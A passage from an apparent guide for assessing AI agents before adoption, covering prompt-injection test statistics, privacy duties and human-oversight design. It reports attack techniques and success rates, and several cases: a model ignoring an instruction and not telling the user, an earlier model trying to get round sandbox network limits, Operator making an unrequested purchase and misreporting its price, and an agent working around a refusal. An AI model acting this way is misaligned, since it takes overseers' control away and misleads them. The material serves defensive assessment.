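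Other tests measure the danger from hostile users. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and in longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 per cent with single messages to 24.7 per cent in conversation, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent. The rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent. These figures are more useful for assessing an agent that talks to the public than one that only employees can instruct.

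A supplier may also say that it has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, but a university study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) suggests that the number means little. Two automated attack tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks against the same small model. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that were new to them. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

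The researchers attribute this to the tools, which kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. The assessor should therefore ask how many different techniques the testers used. The choice of techniques also matters. According to *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, anyone who relied on the other benchmarks would have thought the model was unbreakable.

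A good answer about testing gives the number of attempts, successes and techniques, describes the exact configuration, and explains what counted as a success. There is no agreed standard for such tests. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who ranked specifications for rigorous attack testing second for cost-effectiveness, though several of those authors work for a company that sells such testing. The assessor can run a small trial on the adopter's own configuration, with fake data and perhaps ten different techniques. They should count harmful actions that the agent completed, not just suspicious replies.

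### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can email an agent once can usually email it again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The early agent that blocked 88 per cent of attacks let 12 per cent through. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have succeeded at least once with probability 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72 per cent. To keep that risk below 5 per cent over 100 independent attempts, an agent could fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts.

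Real attempts are not independent, so the formula often gives the wrong answer. The table compares its results with published figures. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the single-attempt figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are from TechFeed.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
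|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

(The Gray Swan test for Opus 4.5 may differ from the later one, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.)

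The measured rates are lower mainly because some tasks are easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always succeed on 12 of an agent's 100 kinds of task and never on the other 88. An attempt on a randomly chosen task would succeed 12 per cent of the time, but repeating it on the same task would always give the same result. Similarly, a hundred rewordings of the same trick tend to succeed or fail together.

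The formula can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from their failures. In the university study, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time against agents trained with the researchers' method. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of a set of tasks. Some of the difference is because the researchers chose those tasks for their known weaknesses.

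Suppose an attacker sends the same 15 emails to 1,000 employees whose assistants have the same model, tools and settings. The attacker is more likely to hijack nearly all of the assistants or none of them than the 20 or so that a success rate of 2 per cent would suggest. The assessor should therefore ask for success rates at several numbers of attempts, and find out whether the system detects and blocks a sender who keeps trying.

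### Limits or instructions

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang end their discussion of deployment risk with eight questions to answer before launch. In shortened form:

1. What can the system do in the outside world, and which of those actions are irreversible or high-impact?
2. What untrusted content can reach its instructions, memory or working context?
3. What sensitive data can it retrieve, generate, store or log?
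4. Are its tools on an approved list, restricted in scope, sandboxed and subject to policy checks?
5. Which actions need a person's confirmation, and does that person see an accurate preview?
6. Has anyone tested it against the main kinds of attack, including direct and indirect prompt injection?
7. Could the organisation reconstruct an incident, including the model version, sources, tool calls and approvals?
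8. Is there a plan to undo bad updates, poisoned documents, unsafe memories, leaked credentials and harmful actions?

This is a good list, and it covers recovery, which the five questions in this section leave out. However, it has no questions about who made the tools or whose identity the agent uses, though the survey discusses both problems elsewhere. The question on testing can also be answered with a simple "yes".

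Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that limits built into the system usually reduce risk more reliably than extra instructions to the model. The payment card with a $500 limit shows why this is plausible, but they reviewed others' research and did not measure the difference themselves.

Two cases from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 support them. In one, the model had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line programs. It found a reason to disregard the rule, fetched a page that way, and didn't tell the user. In the other, an earlier version of the model tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions to search the web, and the sandbox stopped it. Such attempts occurred in less than 0.01 per cent of the output that Anthropic monitored, and no attacker was involved. The sandbox held only because it lacked a flaw that an earlier model had exploited in some training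 environments.

The choice of model also matters. Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent for Opus 5, so the newer model was itself much harder to hijack. Some safeguards outside the model help little, so a supplier's statement that it has safeguards doesn't show how well they work. For Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with its older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones.

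Protection can also make an agent less useful. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags as suspicious, including any information the agent needs from it. Under one attack in the university study, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19 per cent of the time, Help Net Security reports. The researchers instead trained the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With no attack under way, the trained agent completed 64.95 per cent of its tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent before training. Because these figures come from different conditions, they don't show exactly how much PromptGuard reduces task completion. They do show that an agent can become safer without becoming less useful, and that training can sometimes achieve this better than a filter.

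Fixed limits also make an agent less useful. A booking agent that can reach only three airlines will miss a cheaper fare on a fourth. The company in the procurement scenario gave its agent broad access because restrictions would have slowed it down. An assessor can measure this effect by running the same ordinary tasks with and without the limits and comparing how many the agent completes.

The survey's claim is strongest for limits that someone can define in advance, such as a maximum payment or a list of recipients, and weaker where harm depends on meaning. A payment cap doesn't prevent payment of a fake invoice below the cap, and a list of approved recipients doesn't stop the agent from sending one of them the wrong contract. For these risks, the adopter still depends on the model, on filters that sometimes fail, or on a person who checks. But fixed limits would have prevented most of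 the procurement agent's loss. An agent that can pay only existing suppliers, up to a set amount, and can't change their bank details will have to wait whenever somebody wants to use a new supplier, a delay that many finance departments already impose on their staff.

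## Privacy questions

An agent can mishandle personal data even without an attacker. It may read, keep or pass on more than its task requires, and security tests would mostly miss this because every step may be within the agent's permissions. An assessor can find the problem by tracing personal data through one ordinary task, from when the agent first reads it until every copy is deleted.

### Four documents and their status

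*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is the longest of the main privacy documents on agents at 71 pages. It applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to organisations' use of agents and does not cover household use.

*Data protection and privacy risks* is a chapter of a report that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published in January 2026. In another chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO describes the report as early thinking and tells readers not to treat it as guidance, so citing it does not prove a supplier's compliance.

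*Minding Mindful Machines*, which Berrick (2025) wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, surveyed the privacy problems when agents such as Operator were new. The latest document, *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, by Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), has nine recommendations and a checklist. The law firm Linklaters points out that it isn't law but shows what the regulator regards as compliant.

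### Following one rescheduled meeting

Suppose an employee asks a scheduling agent to move Tuesday's meeting with a client called Peter. The agent can read her email, calendar and messages. Peter mentions in one of the emails that he has chemotherapy on Tuesdays.

| Stage | Question | Principle | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | What did the agent read to move the meeting, and what could it have left unread? | Data minimisation: use only the data that the purpose requires | A data-flow diagram and the access log from one test task |
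| Inference | What can the agent work out about Peter, and where does the result go? | Extra protection for sensitive data | Results of a test with an invented medical appointment |
| Memory | What does it remember afterwards, and which other tasks can use it? | Purpose limitation: don't reuse data for an unrelated purpose | Exports of the agent's memory before and after the task |
| Sharing | Which companies received Peter's data, and why? | Transparency and accountability | A list of recipients, with their roles and countries |
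| Retention | When does each copy expire? | Storage limitation: keep data no longer than necessary | A retention schedule and the date of the oldest record in each store |
| Deletion | Can somebody remove every copy if Peter asks? | The right to erasure in EU and UK law | A deletion test |

To move the meeting, the agent needs both people's availability, but not years of email. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, which someone could do by downloading the whole list or just asking the organiser about that employee. The authority also applies data minimisation to each step of a task. When an agent answers an email, the grammar check doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse the text.

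The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give an agent. Some would start with little and add more as the agent proves reliable, while others prefer broad access from the start because they say context improves the results. An adopter can test whether it does by running the same 50 scheduling requests with and without access to employees' messages. If the agent arranges as many meetings without the messages, it's hard to argue that access to them is necessary.

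A data-flow diagram that starts at the inbox may leave out some of the data an agent collects. Berrick notes that some agents take screenshots of the user's browser, which can reveal intimate details, and that records of how people use an agent may also be personal data.

The agent could learn of Peter's illness even if he never mentioned it, for instance from a weekly hospital appointment. EU and UK law treat health data as a special category that needs stronger legal grounds. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an agent could infer and use such data, even if its purpose is unrelated to health. If it could, they need those stronger grounds and should tell people about the possibility, or they could restrict the agent by technical means. Explicit consent is unlikely to help, because it requires a genuine choice and nobody has offered Peter one. To test for this, the assessor can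 add a weekly appointment at a cancer clinic to a fictitious client's calendar, then search the agent's messages and memory for any mention of illness.

The AEPD divides what an agent remembers into stored facts ("Peter has chemotherapy on Tuesdays"), past events (an exchange about moving a meeting) and rules for doing a task (offer clients three alternative times). The rule is useful without Peter's name. The authority also contrasts a single store, from which the agent picks whatever seems relevant, with memory divided by purpose, case and user. With a single store, the agent could bring up the chemotherapy when a colleague asks for help negotiating Peter's contract. An assessor can plant an unusual fact in one case and see whether the agent uses it in another.

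Users don't see all the data that an agent shares. The AEPD points out that every call to an outside tool is in effect an output, so an agent that looks up the route to an oncology unit may disclose something about a person's health to the map service. Processing data on the user's own device avoids some of this sharing, but Berrick warns that demanding tasks may need more computing power than the device has. The agent may also agree to further sharing, for example by accepting cookies to continue a task. The AEPD suggests replacing users' identities with one-time tokens, which would make it harder for an agent to give valid consent or sign a contract in someone's name.

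The PCPD recommends maximum retention periods for personal data, including data in conversation histories, caches and long-term memory. If an organization sets a 90-day limit but still holds older records, it isn't following its retention schedule.

None of the four documents sets out a deletion test, but an assessor can easily design one:

1. Create a fictitious client with an unusual name and have the agent arrange two meetings with him.
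2. Ask for deletion in the way a real client would have to.
3. Search the agent's memory, conversation histories, logs and backups for the name.
4. Ask the supplier for written confirmation from every company that received the data.
5. Start a new session, request another meeting and see whether the agent still knows the client's preferences.

The last step isn't enough by itself, because an agent may keep a record without mentioning it. The AEPD similarly distinguishes switching off stored memory from telling the agent to ignore it.

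### How the documents compare

A dash means that the document has no specific recommendation on the point.

| Stage | ICO | AEPD | Berrick | PCPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Have a justifiable reason for all access | Set an access policy for each purpose | Limit screenshots while users enter passwords or payment details | Fence off what the agent may reach for each purpose |
| Inference | Assess whether the agent could infer sensitive data | Filter data between steps | – | – |
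| Memory | – | Divide it by purpose, case and user | – | Review long-term memory by hand |
| Sharing | Be open about who uses data and why | Identify every third party and its role | Process data on the device where possible | Bind suppliers by contract or other means |
| Retention | Apply the general rules | Set periods for each category of data | – | Set maximum periods |
| Deletion | Design systems so that people can use their rights | Make memory searchable and erasable | – | Erase data that is no longer required |

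The Spanish guidance is the most useful for checking a design, even outside the EU. The Hong Kong guidance is better as a short introduction. The AEPD warns against accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work, but it doesn't report tests of the ones it recommends, and neither do the other three.

The PCPD and the ICO also differ in how much they trust technical fixes for errors. The PCPD suggests having the model work in intermediate steps, giving it reference material to consult, and training it further for the task. The ICO agrees that these methods can help, but adds that models still predict text rather than deduce facts. An assessor should therefore ask for the measured error rate instead of a list of methods.

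The ICO says an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the agent is likely to put people's information at high risk. The AEPD doesn't think every agent needs one, but it advises organisations to review any existing assessment when an agent takes over the work it covers. The first thing to check in an assessment from the supplier or adopter is its date.

### The Hong Kong checklist

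The checklist has 31 items in five stages:

- **Evaluation** (5 items): define the purposes for which the agent will use personal data, and reject agents with unreasonable security risks.
- **Preparation** (6 items): update privacy notices, get the installation files from official channels and train staff.
- **Deployment** (7 items): switch on logging, grant minimum rights and define high-risk operations in advance.
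- **Use** (10 items): review long-term memory, remove old conversation records and withdraw rights for sensitive actions promptly.
- **Uninstallation** (3 items): stop using the agent, export any data that the user needs to keep, and clean up the operating environment.

Separate columns show which items apply to organisations and which to individuals. In the main text, the PCPD applies five of its nine recommendations (minimisation, accuracy, retention, purpose and security) to individuals who process personal data with an agent. The other four, on transparency, access and correction rights, risk assessment, and responsibilities and training, are for organisations only. That restriction makes sense for training, but less so for correction rights. If a freelancer's personal agent stores a mistake about Peter, she should keep the data accurate, but the recommendation to choose an agent that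 supports correction requests doesn't apply to her.

The PCPD referred to *Security Guidelines for the Deployment and Use of AI Agents*, which China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published in July 2026, when preparing the checklist. The PCPD also cites the guidelines for its definition of agentic AI. Their influence probably explains why the PCPD calls its list a "Security Checklist" and why so many items concern installation files, plugins and internet-facing settings. No item covers requests for access or correction, although the main text has a recommendation on both.

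The PCPD had already warned about OpenClaw and other agents in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued alert cautioning security risks*. OpenClaw is open source, and the checklist works best for this kind of software, which people install themselves. A company that rents a scheduling agent may never see an installation file. It can clean up its own computers when it stops using the agent, but the supplier and the model provider may still have copies of its data. The company should add questions about deleting those copies and any backups, since the checklist recommends making backups but includes no advice to delete them.

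Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, describes mainland China's rules as more prescriptive than Hong Kong's and enforced by several agencies. The firm advises organisations operating in both places to start from the stricter mainland standard and add Hong Kong's requirements.

### Who is responsible when the agent chooses the steps

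Data protection law puts most duties on the controller (the "data user" in Hong Kong), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The PCPD and the ICO both reject the idea that an agent could carry legal responsibility, even though an agent that plans its own steps appears to decide part of the "how". The AEPD treats the agent as a means chosen by the controller, who also decides how autonomous it is. The adopter is therefore responsible even for steps that nobody foresaw. The ICO accepts that adopters don't fully control such systems, but they do decide whether to use them and how much risk to tolerate.

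The AEPD suggests classifying the other companies involved by asking what role each would have if a person did the same job without an agent. A website that supplies opening hours and can't link the request to anybody has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives Peter's email is a processor, and so is a supplier that runs the whole agent. A car hire firm that gives the company an employee's billing details is a controller in its own right.

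This works only if the adopter knows which companies the agent will use. The AEPD expects controllers to document their data flows and identify each third party's role, which they can't do in advance if the agent may pick any translation website it finds. An approved list of services, which also helps with security, solves this problem. The assessor can then compare a week of the agent's connections with the data-flow diagram to find any companies missing from the diagram, whose roles nobody has worked out.

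A supplier that also uses customers' messages to train models is more than a processor, even if it says it is "only a processor", as suppliers often do, because training serves the supplier's own purpose. The AEPD accepts that such use may be lawful, but it expects the adopter to find out.

### Limiting the purpose of an open-ended task

The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), the press release that announced the Hong Kong guidance, also illustrates purpose limitation. Three domestic helpers applying for loans had given the lenders their employers' personal details, such as home addresses and phone numbers. The employers had supplied these details for employment purposes, so the regulator found that all three helpers had broken the law and sent them warning letters. An agent could do much the same if an employee told it to complete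 a form that asked for a referee and it copied Peter's phone number from his email signature.

The ICO warns against defining the purpose very broadly, which organisations may do to avoid such problems. "Helping staff with their work" would cover the loan application, the contract negotiation and almost anything else. "Finding times for meetings that the user requests, and sending or changing the invitations" is narrow enough to exclude some actions. To test the wording, the assessor can ask two people to match 20 actions from the log to the stated purposes without conferring. The purposes are too vague if the two people often disagree, and too broad if they can't think of any action that the purposes would exclude.

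A general assistant needs several narrow purposes, each with its own tools and memory. Writing these purposes into the agent's instructions isn't enough because, as Berrick points out, an agent may decide it needs sensitive data to complete a task. The AEPD recommends an enforced access policy for each purpose. The PCPD also advises organisations to specify when a person must oversee the agent, and a request that fits none of the purposes is an obvious case.

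These divisions make the assistant less convenient. An employee who says "sort out my week" may have to approve several changes of purpose, and the agent can't use what it learned in one task to improve another. The ICO expects this conflict to grow as people demand more personal and flexible agents, and doesn't claim to know which technical measures will resolve it. For now, an adopter that can't describe an agent's purposes in a few specific sentences should probably give it fewer tasks.

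### Correcting an agent's memory

Suppose the agent confuses Peter with another client of the same name and stores the note "Peter often cancels". It then offers him only the least popular times. Peter doesn't have an account and may not know that the agent exists, so he first needs to learn about it from a privacy notice and find somebody to contact.

Deleting the note is easy, but the agent may have already copied the claim into a summary or passed it to a sales agent, which now ranks Peter as a poor prospect. The emails that caused the confusion are still in the inbox, so the agent could make the same mistake again. The ICO describes a similar problem with a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on false information. If the agent draws on many sources and makes its own inferences, both the original error and its effects may be hard to find. The remedy could range in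 difficulty from resetting a preference to changing the model.

The AEPD recommends making memory searchable and recording where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. That record lets the company trace the note back to the wrong Peter's emails and find everything derived from it, instead of correcting only the copies it happens to notice.

An assessor can test this by planting a false statement in a test email, letting the agent use it in several tasks, then asking for a correction. The company passes if it finds the summaries and copies as well as the original note, and if the agent doesn't restore the error when it next reads the email. The assessor should also ask whether anyone reconsiders what the agent did because of the error, since correcting the note doesn't undo effects such as the meetings Peter missed.

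Under UK law, data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Peter can dispute a note of how many meetings he cancelled, but if the note says only that he is "unreliable", the company might argue that this is an opinion. It is safer for the agent to store the facts and leave out the judgement.

Peter can also ask for a copy of his data. The AEPD warns that such a request could cover the prompts people type, so Peter may eventually read an employee's comment that he talks too much.

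### When the rules on automated decisions apply

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the AEPD, a decision may have a significant effect if it seriously changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting impact or, in extreme cases, leads to exclusion or discrimination. Where Article 22 applies, the organisation must have one of the permitted grounds, provide safeguards and explain the logic involved. Stricter limits apply to special category data.

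Most scheduling falls well outside these rules. Moving Peter's meeting has no such effect, and neither does the AEPD's example of an agent that sends employees summaries of events that match their interests. But the same software could arrange job interviews, and if it drops applicants who can't attend within a week, it excludes people from work, perhaps including some who are having chemotherapy. The company may think of this as calendar management, so the assessor should ask what happens to people who get no appointment.

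Some cases in between are harder, such as an agent that assigns shifts. One inconvenient shift is probably not significant, but a pattern of them that causes a parent to lose her job is. Since the agent makes each assignment separately, someone has to examine the results over several months to see the pattern.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The reviewer needs the authority, information and time to change the result.

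The ICO describes similar rights in the UK, where organisations must tell people about important automated decisions, and people can contest them or ask for a person to intervene. These rules are changing, and the ICO planned to consult on new guidance in 2026, so a UK adopter should check the current rules. The PCPD recommends keeping a person in control of decisions that may significantly affect individuals. Berrick suggests that organisations may want to keep agents away from such decisions until the agents become more accurate.

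An action can also harm someone without being a decision of this kind. If the agent tells the whole project team why Peter can't come on Tuesday, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the company has still disclosed his illness.

### Detailed logs and data minimisation

A log can protect Peter by showing who used his data and why, but it is also another copy of that data. The PCPD suggests recording what the agent did and when, the tools it used, the data it accessed and the reasons for its decisions. In the same guidance, the PCPD tells organisations to avoid excessive collection but doesn't explain how to do both.

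The AEPD discusses the conflict more openly. It separates risks, such as a breach or an administrator who misuses the log, from harms that are certain. If a company records everything its employees ask an agent, it has put them under surveillance even if nobody leaks the log. Sharing a model between departments makes this worse, because the model's log then collects requests about meetings, complaints and staff illness in one place. The authority recommends that a shared component record only the source and type of each request, and that each activity keep its own log of the content under its own rules.

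The remaining logs can also hold less. The table shows two invented records of the change to Peter's meeting.

| Entry | Full record | Reduced record |
|---|---|---|
| User | Name and email address | A code, with the key stored separately |
| Source | The whole of Peter's email | The email's reference number |
| Reason | "Peter has chemotherapy on Tuesdays" | "Attendee unavailable" |
| Action | The complete calendar entry, before and after | The entry's reference number and the fields that changed |
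| Approval | The name of the person who approved, and the time | The person's code and the time |
| Expiry | None | 30 days, or longer during an investigation |

The reduced record is enough to establish whether the agent changed the meeting without approval, but not to work out why it misread an email that somebody has since deleted. The AEPD itself recommends being able to repeat an agent's decision, which requires the original inputs and intermediate data. A company could reasonably keep full records of decisions about job applicants and reduced records of ordinary meetings.

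Replacing names with codes doesn't make a log anonymous. Someone who knows that only one client cancelled on Tuesday can work out who it was, so the company should also restrict who can read the log and record each time someone reads it.

Investigators want logs that nobody can alter, but a person recorded in them may want their data deleted. One solution is to keep names and message text out of the permanent log and store them in a separate file that the company can erase. Whether this satisfies a deletion request depends on whether the remaining entries still identify the person.

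A company can also keep full records for a short time, then automatically reduce them. If it reduces them after a week and Peter complains after six weeks, it may no longer be able to explain the error. The period should therefore depend on how long people usually take to notice a mistake, which could be months for someone who doesn't know about the agent.

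## Control and human oversight questions

A good log helps a company explain an agent's mistake, but the agent may already have spent company money by then. The company also needs people who can approve, stop and undo what the agent does. An assessor can check for this by following one task from start to finish, such as an office agent ordering supplies or booking travel for staff.

| Stage | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
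|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Who owns the agent? | "The IT department" | A named manager and deputy, either of whom can switch it off without asking anyone |
| Before | Which actions need approval? | "Anything high-risk" | A list of actions and spending limits, and the name of the person who can change it |
| During | Does the reviewer see an accurate preview? | "The agent explains what it plans to do" | The item, seller and final price, taken from the checkout and not from the agent |
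| During | Can someone interrupt the agent? | "There is a stop button" | The result of the last test, including what the agent did after somebody pressed the button |
| After | Can the company trace an action? | "We log everything" | Staff can start from a charge on the company card and find the request and the approval |
| After | Can it reverse the action? | "Users can contact support" | A way to undo each type of action, with the deadline for doing so |
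| After | Who responds to an incident? | "Our security team would handle it" | An on-call rota, a written plan and the date of the last rehearsal |

### Who owns the agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write the joint guidance on adopting agents. In a May 2026 post, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, organisations should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

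One person can hold several of these roles in a small company. But someone who approved the agent's access shouldn't be the only person to review an incident that the access made possible.

The NCSC also wants the people responsible to have the power and the incentive to intervene, which organisations can easily overlook. If a manager's bonus depends on how many orders the agent processes, she has a reason to let a doubtful one through. An assessor can ask what happened the last time somebody paused the agent over a false alarm. The assessor can also phone the deputy on a Saturday and ask them to stop a test agent.

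### The eggs: a stated rule and an enforced one

A developer can state an approval rule without enforcing it. Joshi cites the case of OpenAI's Operator, which made an unrequested $31 purchase of eggs. OpenAI had said the agent would ask for approval first and automatically block high-risk tasks, but nothing enforced the approval rule in this case.

A stated rule relies on the model to identify an action that needs approval and request it, while an enforced rule uses a separate program to block the action until a person consents, whether or not the model classifies it as needing consent. Joshi's account doesn't explain why Operator failed to ask. It may not have identified its next click as completing a purchase. A card that declined every charge until the user confirmed it on her phone would have stopped the purchase anyway.

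Stated rules can also become less effective during a long task. As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warned in August 2026 that an agent may lose important constraints when the system compresses its working context to save space. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

A program can enforce a rule on payments more easily when the agent uses a company's own payment tool, because it can hold back every call, than when the agent clicks through unfamiliar websites, where "Continue" might open a delivery form or place an order. For a browser agent, it therefore makes sense to enforce the rule at the card or the bank.

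An assessor can give the agent a test card and 20 shopping tasks, none of which asks it to buy anything. A single purchase shows that the rule against unapproved purchases isn't reliable. Finding no purchases is weaker evidence, because an agent that wrongly buys something in one task out of eight would still make no purchases in 20 tasks about 7 per cent of the time. A more direct test is to send the payment system a charge without an approval. If the charge goes through, the rule depends on the model following it.

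### What approval costs

If the office agent takes 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 20 hours a day, or the full-time work of two and a half people. Reviewing 10 per cent of them takes two hours. A supplier that promises human approval of every action should be able to say how many reviewers it expects to need.

The same calculation works in reverse. If the log shows that one employee approved 400 actions in two hours, she spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

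### Setting the thresholds

To choose which 10 per cent a person should see, a company can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Approval is worthwhile if

p × c × L > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss if nobody notices, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose that one booking in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and three minutes of her time cost $2. Approval then pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than $400.

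L depends partly on whether the agent's action can be undone. If the agent books the wrong hotel and the company can cancel for free, the loss is a few minutes of somebody's time. If it books the wrong non-refundable flight, the company loses the whole fare.

No company will know these numbers exactly, and for some actions it shouldn't try to calculate them. Past mistakes reveal little about the chance of an attack, and there is no sensible price for sending an employee's passport scan to a stranger. Those actions need a fixed rule. For the office agent, the result might look like this:

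| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo the consequences? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Slight | Yes | The agent acts alone |
| Book a refundable hotel room | Slight | Yes, until the cancellation deadline | The agent acts alone, and someone checks before the deadline |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | Moderate | No | A person approves first |
| Send a passport scan to a travel company | Serious | No | A person approves first |
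| Change a supplier's bank details | Serious | Rarely | The agent has no permission to do this |

The NCSC's August advice describes similar levels of involvement. People "in the loop" approve actions in advance, people "on the loop" watch and can intervene, and some agents run with people "out of the loop". The table applies these levels to each action because a single agent usually needs more than one.

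An agent needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. If only orders above $50 require approval, an agent could place 40 orders of $45 and spend $1,800 without anyone's approval.

Companies may also be wrong about which actions are low-risk. In September 2026, the NCSC published a framework for estimating the risk of automating a given cyber defence action. The lowest-risk actions often advise a person without directly affecting a system. But according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency's Dave Chismon said more research is needed on how to prove that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk.

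Harm thresholds miss some problems that people want to hear about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), while only 34 per cent cited a risky or destructive command. An approval point for ambiguity is useful, but it has to be a stated rule, because the model must first detect the ambiguity.

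### What the reviewer sees

A request for approval may not reveal what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would list the files that the command will change, though the system may have to run the command on a copy of the files first to find out.

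The price in a preview should come from the shop's checkout, because Operator also misreported what the eggs had cost. The approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. An assessor can test this by raising the price in a test shop after the reviewer has clicked "approve" and checking that the agent has to ask again.

A live view of the agent's work doesn't replace a preview. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan next to its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. They also complained that an agent would choose between several valid options, then ask them to confirm only the result. One wanted to see the top three choices first.

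The reviewer also needs to know how far an approval extends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from giving broader permission for a session or longer. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, and should include a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

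Refusals can be just as unclear. One interviewee in the study refused several requests, and the agent then continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. An assessor can refuse a test purchase and see whether the agent tries a different shop.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, recruiting them through professional contacts and referrals. Sixteen used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do.

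The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** they set limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- **Planning together:** they agreed a plan with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.
- **Monitoring in real time:** they watched the agent work and intervened if necessary.
- **Review afterwards:** they checked the finished code, and discussed this more than any other kind.

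In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, users rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning without being prompted. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small enough to check at the end. Checking at the end works for code that hasn't been released, but it is too late if the agent has already bought a flight.

Reviewing the code afterwards was hard too. The developers understood the agent's code less well than their own, and each time they asked for a correction they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. They took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, and that a quick look would reveal any problem. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in the programming language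 Go, which he hadn't known a month earlier. Although he had read every line, he admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and they are probably right that nobody can examine everything an agent does. An adopter should still allow for these shortcuts. If reviewers will judge the agent by its plan, someone should regularly compare a sample of plans with the logs of what the agent did.

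The study's 17 interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. The participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies, using the agents of mid-2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to find oversight harder, which seems likely, but the study didn't test it.

### How often people approve without looking

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They collected 583 responses and kept 203, after removing those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or apparently automated. Of the developers who remained, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

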